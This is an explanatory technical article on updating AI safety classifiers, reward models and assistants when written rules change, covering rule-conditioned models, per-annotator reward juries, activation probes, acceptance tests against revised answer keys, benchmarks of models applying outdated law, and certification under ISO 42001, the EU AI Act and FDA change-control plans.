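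A rule-reading model takes more computing power to run than an ordinary classifier because it has to process the rule as well as the case, and it often writes out its reasoning. OpenAI gives this as one of two main drawbacks of gpt-oss-safeguard, the other being that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing power. Judging one rule at a time multiplies the computation, since 29 rules require 29 calls for each conversation.

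The gap is narrowing for models that don't write long explanations. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that applies editable policy trees to agents' actions. A full review takes about a quarter of a second on one graphics card. The classifier was 93.7% accurate on 7,033 cases, about as accurate as a text-generating model (93.4%) whose typical response took almost nine times as long. The two models also differed in their prompts and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

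OpenAI saves money by running small, fast classifiers first and sending only some of the content to Safety Reasoner. This can bring the original problem back, because the small classifiers are ordinary ones trained on old labels. If a classifier detects violations, and a new edition prohibits something that used to be allowed, it won't send those cases on, and Safety Reasoner can't apply the new text to them. OpenAI's filters in areas such as biology and self-harm detect the topic instead, which is much safer. In the same way, a filter for the payment standard should pick out every answer about passwords, whether or not it seems to comply. A developer who can't afford even this might keep an ordinary classifier and correct its output with a small added component.

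### Reward models that read the rule

A reward model can take the rule as an input too. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, p) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1, p) - r(x, y_2, p)\big)$$

where $p$ is again the text of the rule. A 2024 paper by Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, cited in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), deals with a related idea under the name of context-aware preference modelling.

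Adding $p$ removes the contradiction between labels from different editions. In the earlier mix of 70 old password labels and 30 new ones, all 100 are consistent if each pair comes with the text its annotator applied. The model can learn to prefer eight characters under the old text and 12 under the new one, and the 70 old labels help it learn the difference.

The supplied text has to include everything that decided the label. In 2023 the eight-character answer was preferred because of the burden guideline, not the clause. Given only the clause, the model would wrongly learn that a seven-character minimum makes eight better than 12. A reward model trained this way also has to rank two compliant answers, which the classifiers above never do, so the classifiers' results are only a rough guide. A developer can adapt Song and colleagues' test by scoring the same two answers under both editions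 and counting how often the order reverses when it should.

Editing the text changes the reward model's scores immediately, but it doesn't change an assistant already trained on the old scores. The developer can retrain the assistant on the new scores, but that gives up the advantage of leaving the weights alone. Alternatively, the assistant can write several answers to each question and return the one with the highest score.

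This works only if at least one of the answers complies. If an assistant trained under the old edition gives a compliant answer 5% of the time, 16 independent attempts will include one in about 56% of cases. In the rest, even the highest-scoring answer breaks the rule, so the program needs a minimum score below which it returns nothing. Giving the assistant the current clause as well should make compliant answers more common. If that raised the share to 50%, four attempts would include one about 94% of the time.

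## Adjusting a small component while the main model stays fixed

A developer may already have a reward model or safety classifier without the special training needed to read rules. Instead of replacing that model, the developer can freeze it and use new labels to refit a small component that works on its output. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) does this for an assistant's choice between answers, so that old values don't become locked in. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) does it for a classifier's safe-or-unsafe verdicts. Both methods need new labels because the small component learns from examples, not from the text of the rule.

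### Shared reward functions and individual weights

Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment builds on low-rank reward models. These assume that people's preferences differ along a small number of lines, such as how much they value brevity or caution. The model has $K$ shared reward functions, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_K$, and describes each annotator $n$ by $K$ weights:

$$r_n(x,y) = w_n^\top \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{n,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

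In the version that Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, tested, a frozen reward model turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and each shared function is a weighted sum of them. Training fits the functions and everybody's weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss with a separate reward for each annotator:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w_1,\dots,w_N}\ \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l,\,n)} -\log\sigma\big(w_n^\top[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)]\big)$$

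This requires a dataset that records who made each label. After training, the developer freezes the functions, so adding a new person requires estimating only $K$ numbers, which takes few labels.

Some evidence from real people suggests that this works. Bose and colleagues fitted weights for 20 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, using 50 comparisons from each. The fitted models predicted 66.7% of the workers' other choices, compared with 64.3% for a single reward model shared by everybody. On PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings, the fitted models reached 71.0% and the shared model 61.0% for 643 new users with about four comparisons each. A ten-point gain from about four comparisons is surprisingly large, especially since Ghafouri and colleagues found many inconsistent scores in PRISM, so the result needs an independent check.

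In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) asked 28 volunteers to make 15 comparisons each and used the fitted weights to personalise GPT-4o's answers. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to the ordinary one 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%.

Both tests added new people at roughly the same period. Neither examined what happens when the rules change.

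### Fitting one new annotator

Freedman uses the individual reward models as a jury. The assistant writes several candidate answers, each reward model on the jury ranks them, and a voting rule combines the rankings to pick the answer that the user receives. When values have changed, the developer asks new people a selection of the old questions and fits their weights with the functions frozen:

$$\hat{w} = \underset{w}{\arg\min}\ \sum_i -\log\sigma(w^\top d_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad d_i = \phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \phi(x_i,y_{l,i})$$

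The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the weights from growing without limit when the answers happen to be perfectly consistent.

Suppose there are two shared functions, one that scores how easy advice is to follow and one that scores how much protection it gives. A new annotator answers six old questions. In three of them, the responses differ by one point of protection and nothing else, and she chooses the more protective response every time. In the other three, they differ by one point of ease, and she chooses the easier response twice. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value in Freedman's experiments, the best weights satisfy

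$$w_{\text{ease}} = 3\,\sigma(-w_{\text{ease}}) - 1, \qquad w_{\text{protection}} = 3\,\sigma(-w_{\text{protection}})$$

and the solutions are about 0.29 and 0.88. The table applies them to the shop owner's question, alongside the weights of an earlier annotator who cared more about ease.

| Answer | Ease | Protection | Earlier annotator (0.90, 0.30) | New annotator (0.29, 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
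| 8 characters | 2 | 1 | 2.10 | 1.46 |
| 12 characters | 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 2.05 |

The new annotator's reward model ranks the 12-character answer first, although none of the six questions needed to mention passwords. The score gap of 0.59 means she would choose that answer with a probability of about 0.64.

The result depends on the choice of questions. If all six had involved responses with equal protection, her answers would have revealed nothing about that weight, and the penalty would have set it to zero. Freedman picked questions with a language model and manual filtering, and suggests choosing the most informative ones in future. In a test by Shenfeld and colleagues, 15 answers to questions chosen for their uncertainty were as useful as more than 40 answers to random questions.

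### When the old functions cannot express the new rule

The method works only if some combination of the frozen functions gives the right ranking under the new rule. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robotics paper, makes the general point that a finite set of features limits which reward functions a system can learn.

A new clause can easily fall outside that limit. Suppose a new rule requires advice to name the edition of the standard it relies on. Two answers both recommend 12 characters, but only one names the edition. They have the same scores for ease and protection, so $d = (0,0)$, and the model gives each answer a probability of one half whatever the weights are. Labels on this pair therefore cannot change the weights, however many are collected.

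Even familiar clauses can cause problems if they change in opposite directions, as the rules on password length and lockouts did in PCI DSS version 4.0. Under the new edition and the guideline about burden, the developer wants the more protective answer on passwords and the easier one on lockouts. If the responses to both questions have the scores in the table, the differences are $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. These are negatives of each other, so any weights that rank one pair correctly rank the other wrongly.

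Real systems have more functions, but not many more. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six functions on their version of PRISM, to which they had added synthetic labels. Six weights can describe a broad change in values much better than they can describe a change to one numbered clause. A developer can check whether the existing functions cover a new clause by labelling some pairs on it, fitting weights to half of them and predicting the rest. If accuracy stays near 50%, they probably don't. The developer may be able to add a function trained on the same 4,096 numbers, but that needs more labels than fitting a single weight.

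### Simulated annotators from three centuries

To test the method on a large change in values, Freedman simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The shared functions were six moral concerns from a psychology questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose them by hand, so the experiment didn't test whether a system could learn suitable functions from data.

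Each century had two groups of annotators, and Freedman also set their average weights by hand. Three quarters of the 16th-century annotators were "traditionalists", with a weight of 1.2 on authority and −1.0 on equality. In the 21st century, 70% were "progressives", with −0.4 on authority and 1.2 on equality. Unlike LoRe, the method allows negative weights. Without them, it couldn't represent people who object to something that others value.

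Claude Opus 5 wrote 78 answers to nine moral questions, and two separate instances rated every answer on the six concerns. Each simulated annotator then made 20 comparisons. On new questions, reward models fitted to these comparisons ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way as the annotators' true weights.

Freedman assembled juries of 30 and repeated each vote with 200 random juries. On whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men, 16th-century juries chose a refusal based on religious order, 20th-century juries chose to extend the vote to women who had earned it through war work, and 21st-century juries chose equal rights without conditions. All four voting rules produced these same winners. But when a jury had ten members from each century, the result depended on the rule.

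| Voting rule | How it picks the winner | Most frequent winner, mixed jury |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | 16th-century answer (55% of juries) |
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first places and transfers its votes | 16th-century answer (67%) |
| Borda count | Points for each place in the ranking | 20th-century answer (66%) |
| Copeland's method | Most head-to-head majority wins | 20th-century answer (66%) |

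Across three questions, juries chose the same winner under every voting rule in seven of nine cases when they were single-century and in one of three when they were mixed. Freedman favours instant runoff because language models often write several near-identical answers, which would split the vote under plurality voting.

This is much weaker evidence than a field test. The simulated people chose using the same formula and the same six functions that the method later fitted to them, so the main condition, that the old functions can express the new values, was true from the start. Freedman acknowledges that the winners of single-century juries "largely follow by construction". The experiment shows that 20 comparisons can recover six weights when the model of human choice is right, and that the voting rule can decide the outcome. It can't show how often real changes in values fit the old functions.

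In the basic method, the mixed jury also keeps counting the votes of people who applied a retired edition of the rules, because new members join the pool and old ones stay. When a rule has an effective date, the developer should remove those people's reward models on that date. Compliance with a mandatory clause shouldn't depend on a vote at all. It is safer to reject every candidate answer that breaks the clause and let the jury choose among the rest.

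### How closely a jury can follow changing values

For gradual change, Freedman proposes a sliding window. In every period, the developer recruits $N$ new annotators, and only those from the last $\omega$ periods stay on the jury. Rankings depend on the proportions between a person's weights and not on their overall size, so Freedman rescales every set of weights to length 1 and calls the result a direction, $u$. The distance between the fitted jury $\hat{\mu}_t$ and the current population $\mu_t$ then has an upper limit:

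$$W_1(\hat{\mu}_t,\mu_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\omega N}\sum_{s,n}\lVert \hat{u}_{s,n}-u_{s,n}\rVert \;+\; W_1(\tilde{\mu}_t,\bar{\mu}_t) \;+\; \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the average distance the members of one group would have to move to match the other. The first term on the right is the average error in the fitted directions. The middle term is sampling error, the distance between the jurors' true directions, $\tilde{\mu}_t$, and the average population over the window, $\bar{\mu}_t$. The last term covers staleness, where $\delta$ is the most the population can move in one period.

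With $\delta = 0.1$ and a window of five periods, staleness adds at most 0.2. A one-period window removes the staleness but leaves a fifth as many jurors, so sampling error rises. With six functions, Freedman expects sampling error to shrink roughly as the fifth root of the number of jurors, so halving it would take about 32 times as many.

The bound is less helpful when a rule changes overnight, because $\delta$ must then be at least as large as the whole jump, and a long window makes the bound too loose to be useful. The bound also defines a person's true direction as the best approximation that the frozen functions allow. If those functions can't represent a clause, it adds nothing to the measured error, so the jury could appear to match the population perfectly while ignoring that clause.

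### Correcting a safety classifier from its activations

Regime-Conditional Verification adjusts a classifier that already gives a verdict of safe or unsafe on each prompt and response. The classifier's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its verdict, contain more information about the text than the verdict uses. Sandoval and Topcu train small linear models, called probes, to estimate from the activations whether the verdict agrees with the deployer's rule:

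$$\hat{p} = \sigma(v_Y^\top Z + b_Y)$$

$Z$ is a list of 4,096 or 5,120 activations, depending on the classifier, and $Y$ is the verdict. If the estimated probability of agreement, $\hat{p}$, is below one half, the system reverses the verdict.

"Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts each have their own probe, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Using two probes instead of one raised agreement with the rule in all 60 paired comparisons. A "safe" verdict is wrong exactly when the content breaks the rule, so the probes are in effect two small new classifiers that learn the deployer's rule from features the old classifier already computes.

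Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers on PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, another set of labelled prompts and responses. GPT-5-Nano labelled 16,422 items from PKU-SafeRLHF and 11,708 from WildGuardMix according to the deployer's written policy. Sandoval and Topcu used 80% of these labels, about 13,100 and 9,400, to fit and calibrate the probes. The table gives results on the remaining items, in per cent.

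| Dataset and classifier | Agreement with the policy labels | Missed violations caught | Safe items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-Guard-3 | 86.4 → 92.6 | 70.3 | 4.9 → 8.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6 → 93.2 | 38.3 | 12.0 → 6.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7 → 92.0 | 80.6 | 1.8 → 8.8 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama-Guard-3 | 92.3 → 94.3 | 34.6 | 4.1 → 2.6 |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2 → 94.5 | 29.1 | 3.8 → 2.6 |
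| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8 → 93.3 | 54.6 | 0.5 → 2.8 |

These gains come partly from agreeing with GPT-5-Nano's mistakes. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the same verdicts against the datasets' human labels, agreement rose in four cases and fell in two. WildGuard's agreement on WildGuardMix dropped from 98.7% to 95.7%. The starting figure is probably inflated, because most of those items came from WildGuard's training data.

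The policy also prohibits agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the response itself contains nothing harmful. Two of the classifiers had never learned this clause. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they caught about 12 percentage points fewer violations of it than of familiar clauses. The probes reduced this gap to 1.8 points or less, but a gap remained on WildGuardMix. Probes can therefore adapt an old model to a new clause if the model's activations happen to carry the relevant information. Thousands of activations are much more likely to carry it than six reward functions are, but training the probes also takes far more labels than fitting a juror's weights.

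### Watching for drift and repairing the probes

The probes' estimates also serve as an alarm, since an unusual number of doubtful verdicts probably means the content has changed. Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama-Guard-3 by mixing in harmful categories that the probes hadn't been trained on, slowly raising their share to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of the items. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no new category.

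This alarm won't detect a new edition of a rule. If the password minimum rises and shop owners keep asking the same questions, the activations stay the same, and the probes still show agreement with the old rule. The rule register has to trigger that update.

After an alarm, the deployer labels 300 recent items, refits the probes and tests them on 300 others. The repair passes if the system's rates of catching violations and blocking safe items are each no more than five percentage points worse than before the drift. If it fails, the deployer can add up to three more batches of 300. This procedure repaired 79 of 100 cases and used a median of 600 labels across all cases. The new probes caught more violations than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 repaired cases, so some of the repairs changed little. Using all the available data, up to 3,720 labels, raised the number of repaired cases to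 87.

Fine-tuning the classifier is the last resort, and Sandoval and Topcu tried it on one failed case. With 480 labels, the fine-tuned classifier alone caught 6.3 percentage points more violations but blocked too many safe items in four of five runs. Adding refitted probes brought all five runs within the limits on a larger test set. But the original classifier with refitted probes also passed the larger test, so the case doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary.

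The 600-label figure may be too low for a rule change. In the fine-tuning test, the refitted probes learned from the original labels as well as the new ones. Reusing the original labels makes sense when only the content has changed, but after a rule change the deployer would first have to remove or relabel the affected items.

### Labels, reach and inspection

| | Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment | Regime-Conditional Verification |
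|---|---|---|
| Labels before first use | A large preference dataset that identifies annotators | About 9,400 or 13,100 in the main tests |
| Labels for an update | 20 for each new annotator in the simulation, so 600 for a jury of 30 | Median of 600 after drift, at most 1,500 |
| What an update can change | Which candidate answer the user receives | Whether the classifier passes or blocks an item |
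| Main condition | The old reward functions can express the new value | The deployer can read the classifier's activations, and these reflect the new rule |
| What an outsider can inspect | Each juror's weights and ranking, and the vote count | The original verdict, the estimated chance of error and every reversal |

The updates seem to require similar resources, but their labels come from different sources. A jury needs at least 30 people to represent 30 points of view, whereas one annotator or a judge model can label 600 items for a probe. A company that reaches its classifier only through an outside service usually can't read the activations. Probes that used only the classifier's confidence score caught 10 to 48 percentage points fewer of the missed violations.

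An outsider can recount a jury's vote, but the weights behind it may be hard to interpret. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that the split into functions and weights isn't unique. Mixing two functions and adjusting everyone's weights to compensate gives the same rewards, so a weight of 0.88 on a learned function has no fixed meaning. They had GPT-4 name each function after reading the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates what annotators have in common from what divides them, so that people can examine each separately. Freedman's six moral concerns are easy to interpret because a person chose them. A probe's thousands of weights can't be matched to a clause, so an assessor has to sample the reversed verdicts and compare each with the rule.

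## Testing the result and showing it to an assessor

After an update, the system can still give wrong answers about a revised clause, and its answers on unrelated matters can get worse. Developers use an acceptance test to decide whether the updated system is good enough to replace the old one. They should set the test cases and pass marks before seeing any results. If the system is certified, an assessor may ask for the results and a record of what changed.

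### Correcting the test first

The developer should correct the test before changing the training data. Suppose 4% of the test cases concern changed clauses and the answer key still follows the old edition. A model that applies the new edition without error would score 96%, while the old model could score 100%. A developer who trusts this test will reject the update, or keep adjusting the new model until it gives obsolete answers again.

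Answer keys go out of date without warning. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) rechecked a benchmark of Thai legal questions based on the statutes of 2024 and found that, two years later, 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the law. The paper also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that none graded models on which version of the law they used.

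People who know the standard should label the new test cases, without help from the judge model that relabelled the training data. Otherwise the test will repeat that model's misreadings of the standard, as could have happened in the TRACE experiments.

The old model is also worth running on the corrected test, where it should fail most of the cases on changed clauses. If it passes them, both editions probably give the same answer to those questions, and a good score from the new model would mean little. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, automated a similar check for a benchmark on French tax law, using a program that dropped any question whose correct figure still appeared in the current text of the law.

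### What a good average can hide

Suppose a test has 2,000 cases, of which 80, or 4%, concern changed clauses. If $c$ is the accuracy on those cases and $u$ the accuracy on the rest, the overall accuracy is

$$A = 0.04\,c + 0.96\,u$$

With $A$ at 97% and $u$ at 99%, $c$ is only 49%. The old model, which fails all 80 changed cases, still scores about 95%. A developer who sees the score rise from 95% to 97% may think the update worked, although the new model breaks the new rule in about half of the changed cases.

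The invented results below come from such an update.

| Test | Cases | Result | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clauses together | 2,000 | 1,940 right (97.0%) | None | – |
| Changed clauses | 80 | 39 right (48.8%) | 78 right | Fail |
| Unchanged clauses | 1,920 | 1,901 right (99.0%) | At most 10 below the old model's 1,905 | Pass |
| Changed clauses, asked for two dates | 80 pairs | 33 pairs right | 76 pairs right | Fail |
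| Answers that follow the old edition | 80 | 35 | None | Fail |
| General ability | 1,000 | 702 right | At most 15 below the old model's 706 | Pass |

The changed clauses need an absolute pass mark because the old model's performance doesn't show how well a system should apply the new rule. Unchanged clauses and general ability are best compared with the old model. General ability needs its own row because a compliance test can miss the kind of damage TRACE caused when run without its retention penalty.

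Even a separate total for unchanged clauses can hide a problem. The drop from 1,905 to 1,901 might mean that the new model fails four cases the old one got right, or that it fails 24 such cases and gets right 20 that the old one failed. The developer should list and read every case that only the old model got right. If most of the 24 concern one clause, the update has probably made the model worse on that clause.

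The test also needs enough cases to support its pass mark. If the system gets all 80 changed cases right, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 3.7% of similar questions. Getting that limit below 1% takes 299 cases without a failure. Repeating one question many times shows whether the system answers it consistently, but it doesn't replace testing different questions. A program can produce most of the variants for a clause that contains a number.

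### Asking about two dates

A shop owner asks what minimum password length the standard requires for office staff on a system that accepts long passwords. The correct answer is seven characters for 1 February 2025 and 12 for 1 June 2025. The test should give credit only if both answers are right, because a system that always answers 12 would pass an ordinary test of the new rule. The question should avoid 31 March, the disputed first day of that rule.

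A test question can include the date as part of the story, as people usually do when they ask for advice. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents 312 questions of this kind, built from German statutes and checked by experts. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful then, but an amendment that took effect in August would have made it lawful. A model that applies current law gets the case wrong. Another question tests for the opposite mistake, applying outdated law. A tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025, a month after email became sufficient, and a model trained on older law may say that the objection needs a handwritten signature.

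Prior and colleagues call the first mistake recency bias and the second post-cutoff staleness. They found severe staleness when models answered from memory. Retrieving only the versions of the law in force on the relevant date helped with every type of question. Ordinary web search helped inconsistently and often led models to current law when the case required an older version.

### How often models apply the wrong edition

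Studies from 2025 mostly found that models relied on outdated knowledge. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika and colleagues (2025) collected 16,501 medical questions from systematic reviews, including 512 whose answers had changed over time, and found outdated knowledge in all eight models they tested. *LawShift*, a NeurIPS 2025 benchmark, tests predictions of court judgments under 31 types of statutory change. It found significant limitations in the five models it tested. According to *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a study of Taiwanese law, the main limitation was that the models fell back on outdated legal concepts from training.

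The opposite error, applying a new rule to a case the old one still governs, can be just as common. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on samples from a set of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. A new Civil Code had taken effect in 2021, but the older statutes still governed many disputes about earlier events. Given the facts and claims of each case, the models had to select the provisions that applied, each in the right version. On a scale from 0 to 1, all nine scored above 0.70 when the new code applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Applying the new code to an old-law case accounted for 69–94% of errors, depending on the model.

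When Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked which version of the law it came from, the models answered correctly 88–100% of the time, so ignorance of the old law doesn't fully explain their low scores on it. Reminding the models that laws have time limits raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's old-law score from about 0.14 to 0.5, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 0.02 to a little over 0.1. An acceptance test therefore needs realistic cases, because a model that can tell two editions apart may still apply the wrong one.

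*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models knew when a medical guideline had changed. For each year from 2000 to 2026, it asked them whether a statement from the old version was correct and whether one from the new version was. GPT-5 switched its answers at the right time in 3.64% of cases, apparently two of 55, and 78% of its answer patterns were inconsistent. The test is strict because each case needs 54 correct answers. A model with a 98% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would get all 54 right only about a third of the time. But GPT-5 also did badly on ordinary multiple-choice questions about old guidelines, getting 38% right compared with 80% for current ones.

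Giving models the right text removes much of the problem, though how much it helps depends on the questions. Cymbler and colleagues tested eleven models on 209 questions about French tax rules on particular dates. The models averaged 3.0% from memory and 2.7% when they could search only the current law. With a search that selected the version for the date in the question, they averaged 98.3%. The first two scores are low partly because Cymbler and colleagues had removed every question that any of the models could answer from memory. The high score is more informative because it shows that these models could use the right version once the search had found it.

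Akarajaradwong and colleagues found a much smaller effect with questions from real Thai court decisions, which they did not make hard in this way. They gave 13 open models the provisions that the court had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or in their current form. A panel of three judge models scored the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar examination's marking scheme.

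| Provisions in the case | Cases | Score lost with the current text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended, wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amended, rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

The unchanged cases serve as a control, and their loss of 0.01 shows that the other losses come from the outdated text. Those losses are modest partly because the models often failed even with the right text, reaching the court's verdict in only 59% of cases on amended law. The best of the 13 models lost 1.35 points on repealed provisions, so a more capable system may lose more from outdated text.

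In these results, even small edits lowered performance if they changed a rule, while large changes in wording alone did not. A developer therefore can't choose which clauses an acceptance test should cover by comparing how much of the text changed. Changing 7 to 12 in a password clause changes the rule, but the clause would rank near the bottom in that comparison.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also conclude that checking citations misses the problem, because the models mostly cited the right provisions whichever text they had. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the citation score fell by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the rule had changed, about the same proportion as 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 10. Their point still holds, since an answer can cite Requirement 8.3.6 correctly but give its old minimum.

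### Answers that mix two editions

An answer can follow only part of a revision, so a right-or-wrong mark is too coarse. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 1,709 old medical recommendations with evidence from the updated guidelines. A judge model assessed whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included every relevant detail of the new recommendation. Of the answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, 98.0% reflected the change and 91.6% were clinically correct, but only 77.9% were complete.

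Some incomplete answers are harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong. Outdated content was less common, appearing in 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers overall and in 10.7% when the revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence reduced the overall rate to 4.3% but didn't make significantly more answers complete. Every prompt contained the old recommendation, so some of the outdated content may have come from there, which is another reason to supply only the clauses in force on the relevant date.

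For the password clause, the answer "use at least seven characters, and preferably 12" mixes both editions. "Use 12 characters" follows the new rule but may leave out the exception for systems that can't support 12. The test should record separately whether an answer follows the new rule, includes the exceptions that matter to the user, and keeps anything from the old rule. Testers can search the answers for phrases from the old rows of the rule register, such as "seven characters" and the retired number 8.2.3. A person has to read the matches, because an answer may correctly mention that the minimum used to be seven.

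A program can check most answers about numbers, and Cymbler and colleagues recommend scoring this way wherever possible. They argue that a judge model can share the bias of the model it checks and accept an outdated figure because it looks familiar. A developer who uses a judge for less exact clauses should test the judge too. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, designed a test for this that adapts easily to the password clause:

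| Answer | Date in the question | Correct verdict on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a minimum of seven | June 2025 | Outdated |
| Gives a minimum of 12 | June 2025 | Current |
| Gives a minimum of seven | June 2023 | Current |
| Relies on an old clause that was reworded but still applies | June 2025 | Current |

A judge that objects to everything old would catch the first answer, but it would also reject the last two.

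Shah and colleagues used 48 cases in which one internet standard had replaced another. Four judge models read the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, sometimes with a record of which documents had been replaced. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would have. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 retired documents as in force.

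| Judge | Caught without the record | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges gave the record more weight than the documents they were given. Warning them that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for the first three, but it also brought back false alarms. Keeping the two checks separate seems better for a developer with a rule register. A program can look up the clause in the register, while a judge compares the texts without seeing the register entry. If they disagree, either the judge is wrong or the register has a gap, and a person should find out which.

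### What assessors ask about AI systems

So far, the certificate has belonged to the shop, and the assistant has only given advice about it. AI systems and their developers can also be certified, and the assessor then examines the update as well.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI. A certificate under the standard doesn't directly show whether a model's answers are right. The standard's data controls cover how an organisation acquires data, checks its quality, records where it came from and prepares it for use. Certificates normally last three years, with a follow-up audit at least once a year. At such an audit, the auditor might pick the password change and ask when the organisation noticed it, which labels it revised, who approved the new model and what the tests showed. Retraining a model doesn't by itself reopen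 the certificate, but the auditor can record a fault if the organisation ignored its own procedure for changes.

The European Union's AI Act regulates individual systems and sets the strictest duties for uses it classes as high-risk. A password assistant would probably not be in that class, but a system that ranks job applicants would. Article 10 requires providers to manage how they label, clean and update their training, validation and test data, and to state what they assume the data measures. The edition of the rules behind a label is one such assumption. Providers must also describe the origin of the data and the labelling procedure in the technical documentation, and keep that documentation for ten years. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically while it runs.

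High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market, though for most of the listed uses the provider carries it out itself. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that wasn't planned for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

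The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for approving updates in advance. Its predetermined change control plans apply to medical devices that contain AI. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects, according to Vecchione's report on an earlier version of the guidance, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (law firm Ballard Spahr, *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*).

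Suppose a device flags scans for follow-up under a clinical guideline, and the guideline's size threshold for a suspicious finding is likely to change. The plan could commit the manufacturer to relabelling scans with findings between the old and new thresholds, retraining the model, and releasing it only if it passes tests like those in the table above. The manufacturer has to foresee the kind of revision, but not the exact threshold. If the device instead had to diagnose a different disease under the new guideline, the plan would almost certainly not cover it.

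### A standard that changes every quarter

At least one AI certification scheme revises its requirements on a short, fixed cycle. In 2025 a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The wiki page *AIUC-1* on ai-era.pages.dev quotes the company's website as saying that the standard "is updated formally each quarter". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists certified companies, says certification also involves quarterly red-teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave.

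This schedule leaves little time for some of the methods described earlier, since collecting human preferences can take nearly half a quarter before any training or testing begins. A developer certified under such a standard would need either models that read the rules or a relabelling process that is ready to run when each edition appears. The certificate is also of little use to a customer unless it names the edition the assessor applied.

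### Which updates reopen a certificate

The table gives a rough guide to what an assessor can inspect after each kind of update.

| Update | Evidence it can leave | Likely effect on an existing certificate |
|---|---|---|
| New rule text for a rule-reading model | Both texts, the date of the switch, the clause supplied for each verdict, test results | Least likely to reopen it, if the first assessment covered changes of text |
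| Refitted small component | The new labels, old and new component weights, every reversed verdict, test results | May need review, but easy to plan for |
| New weights for the main model | A snapshot of the data, training settings, both versions of the model, full test results | Most likely to reopen it, because any answer may have changed |

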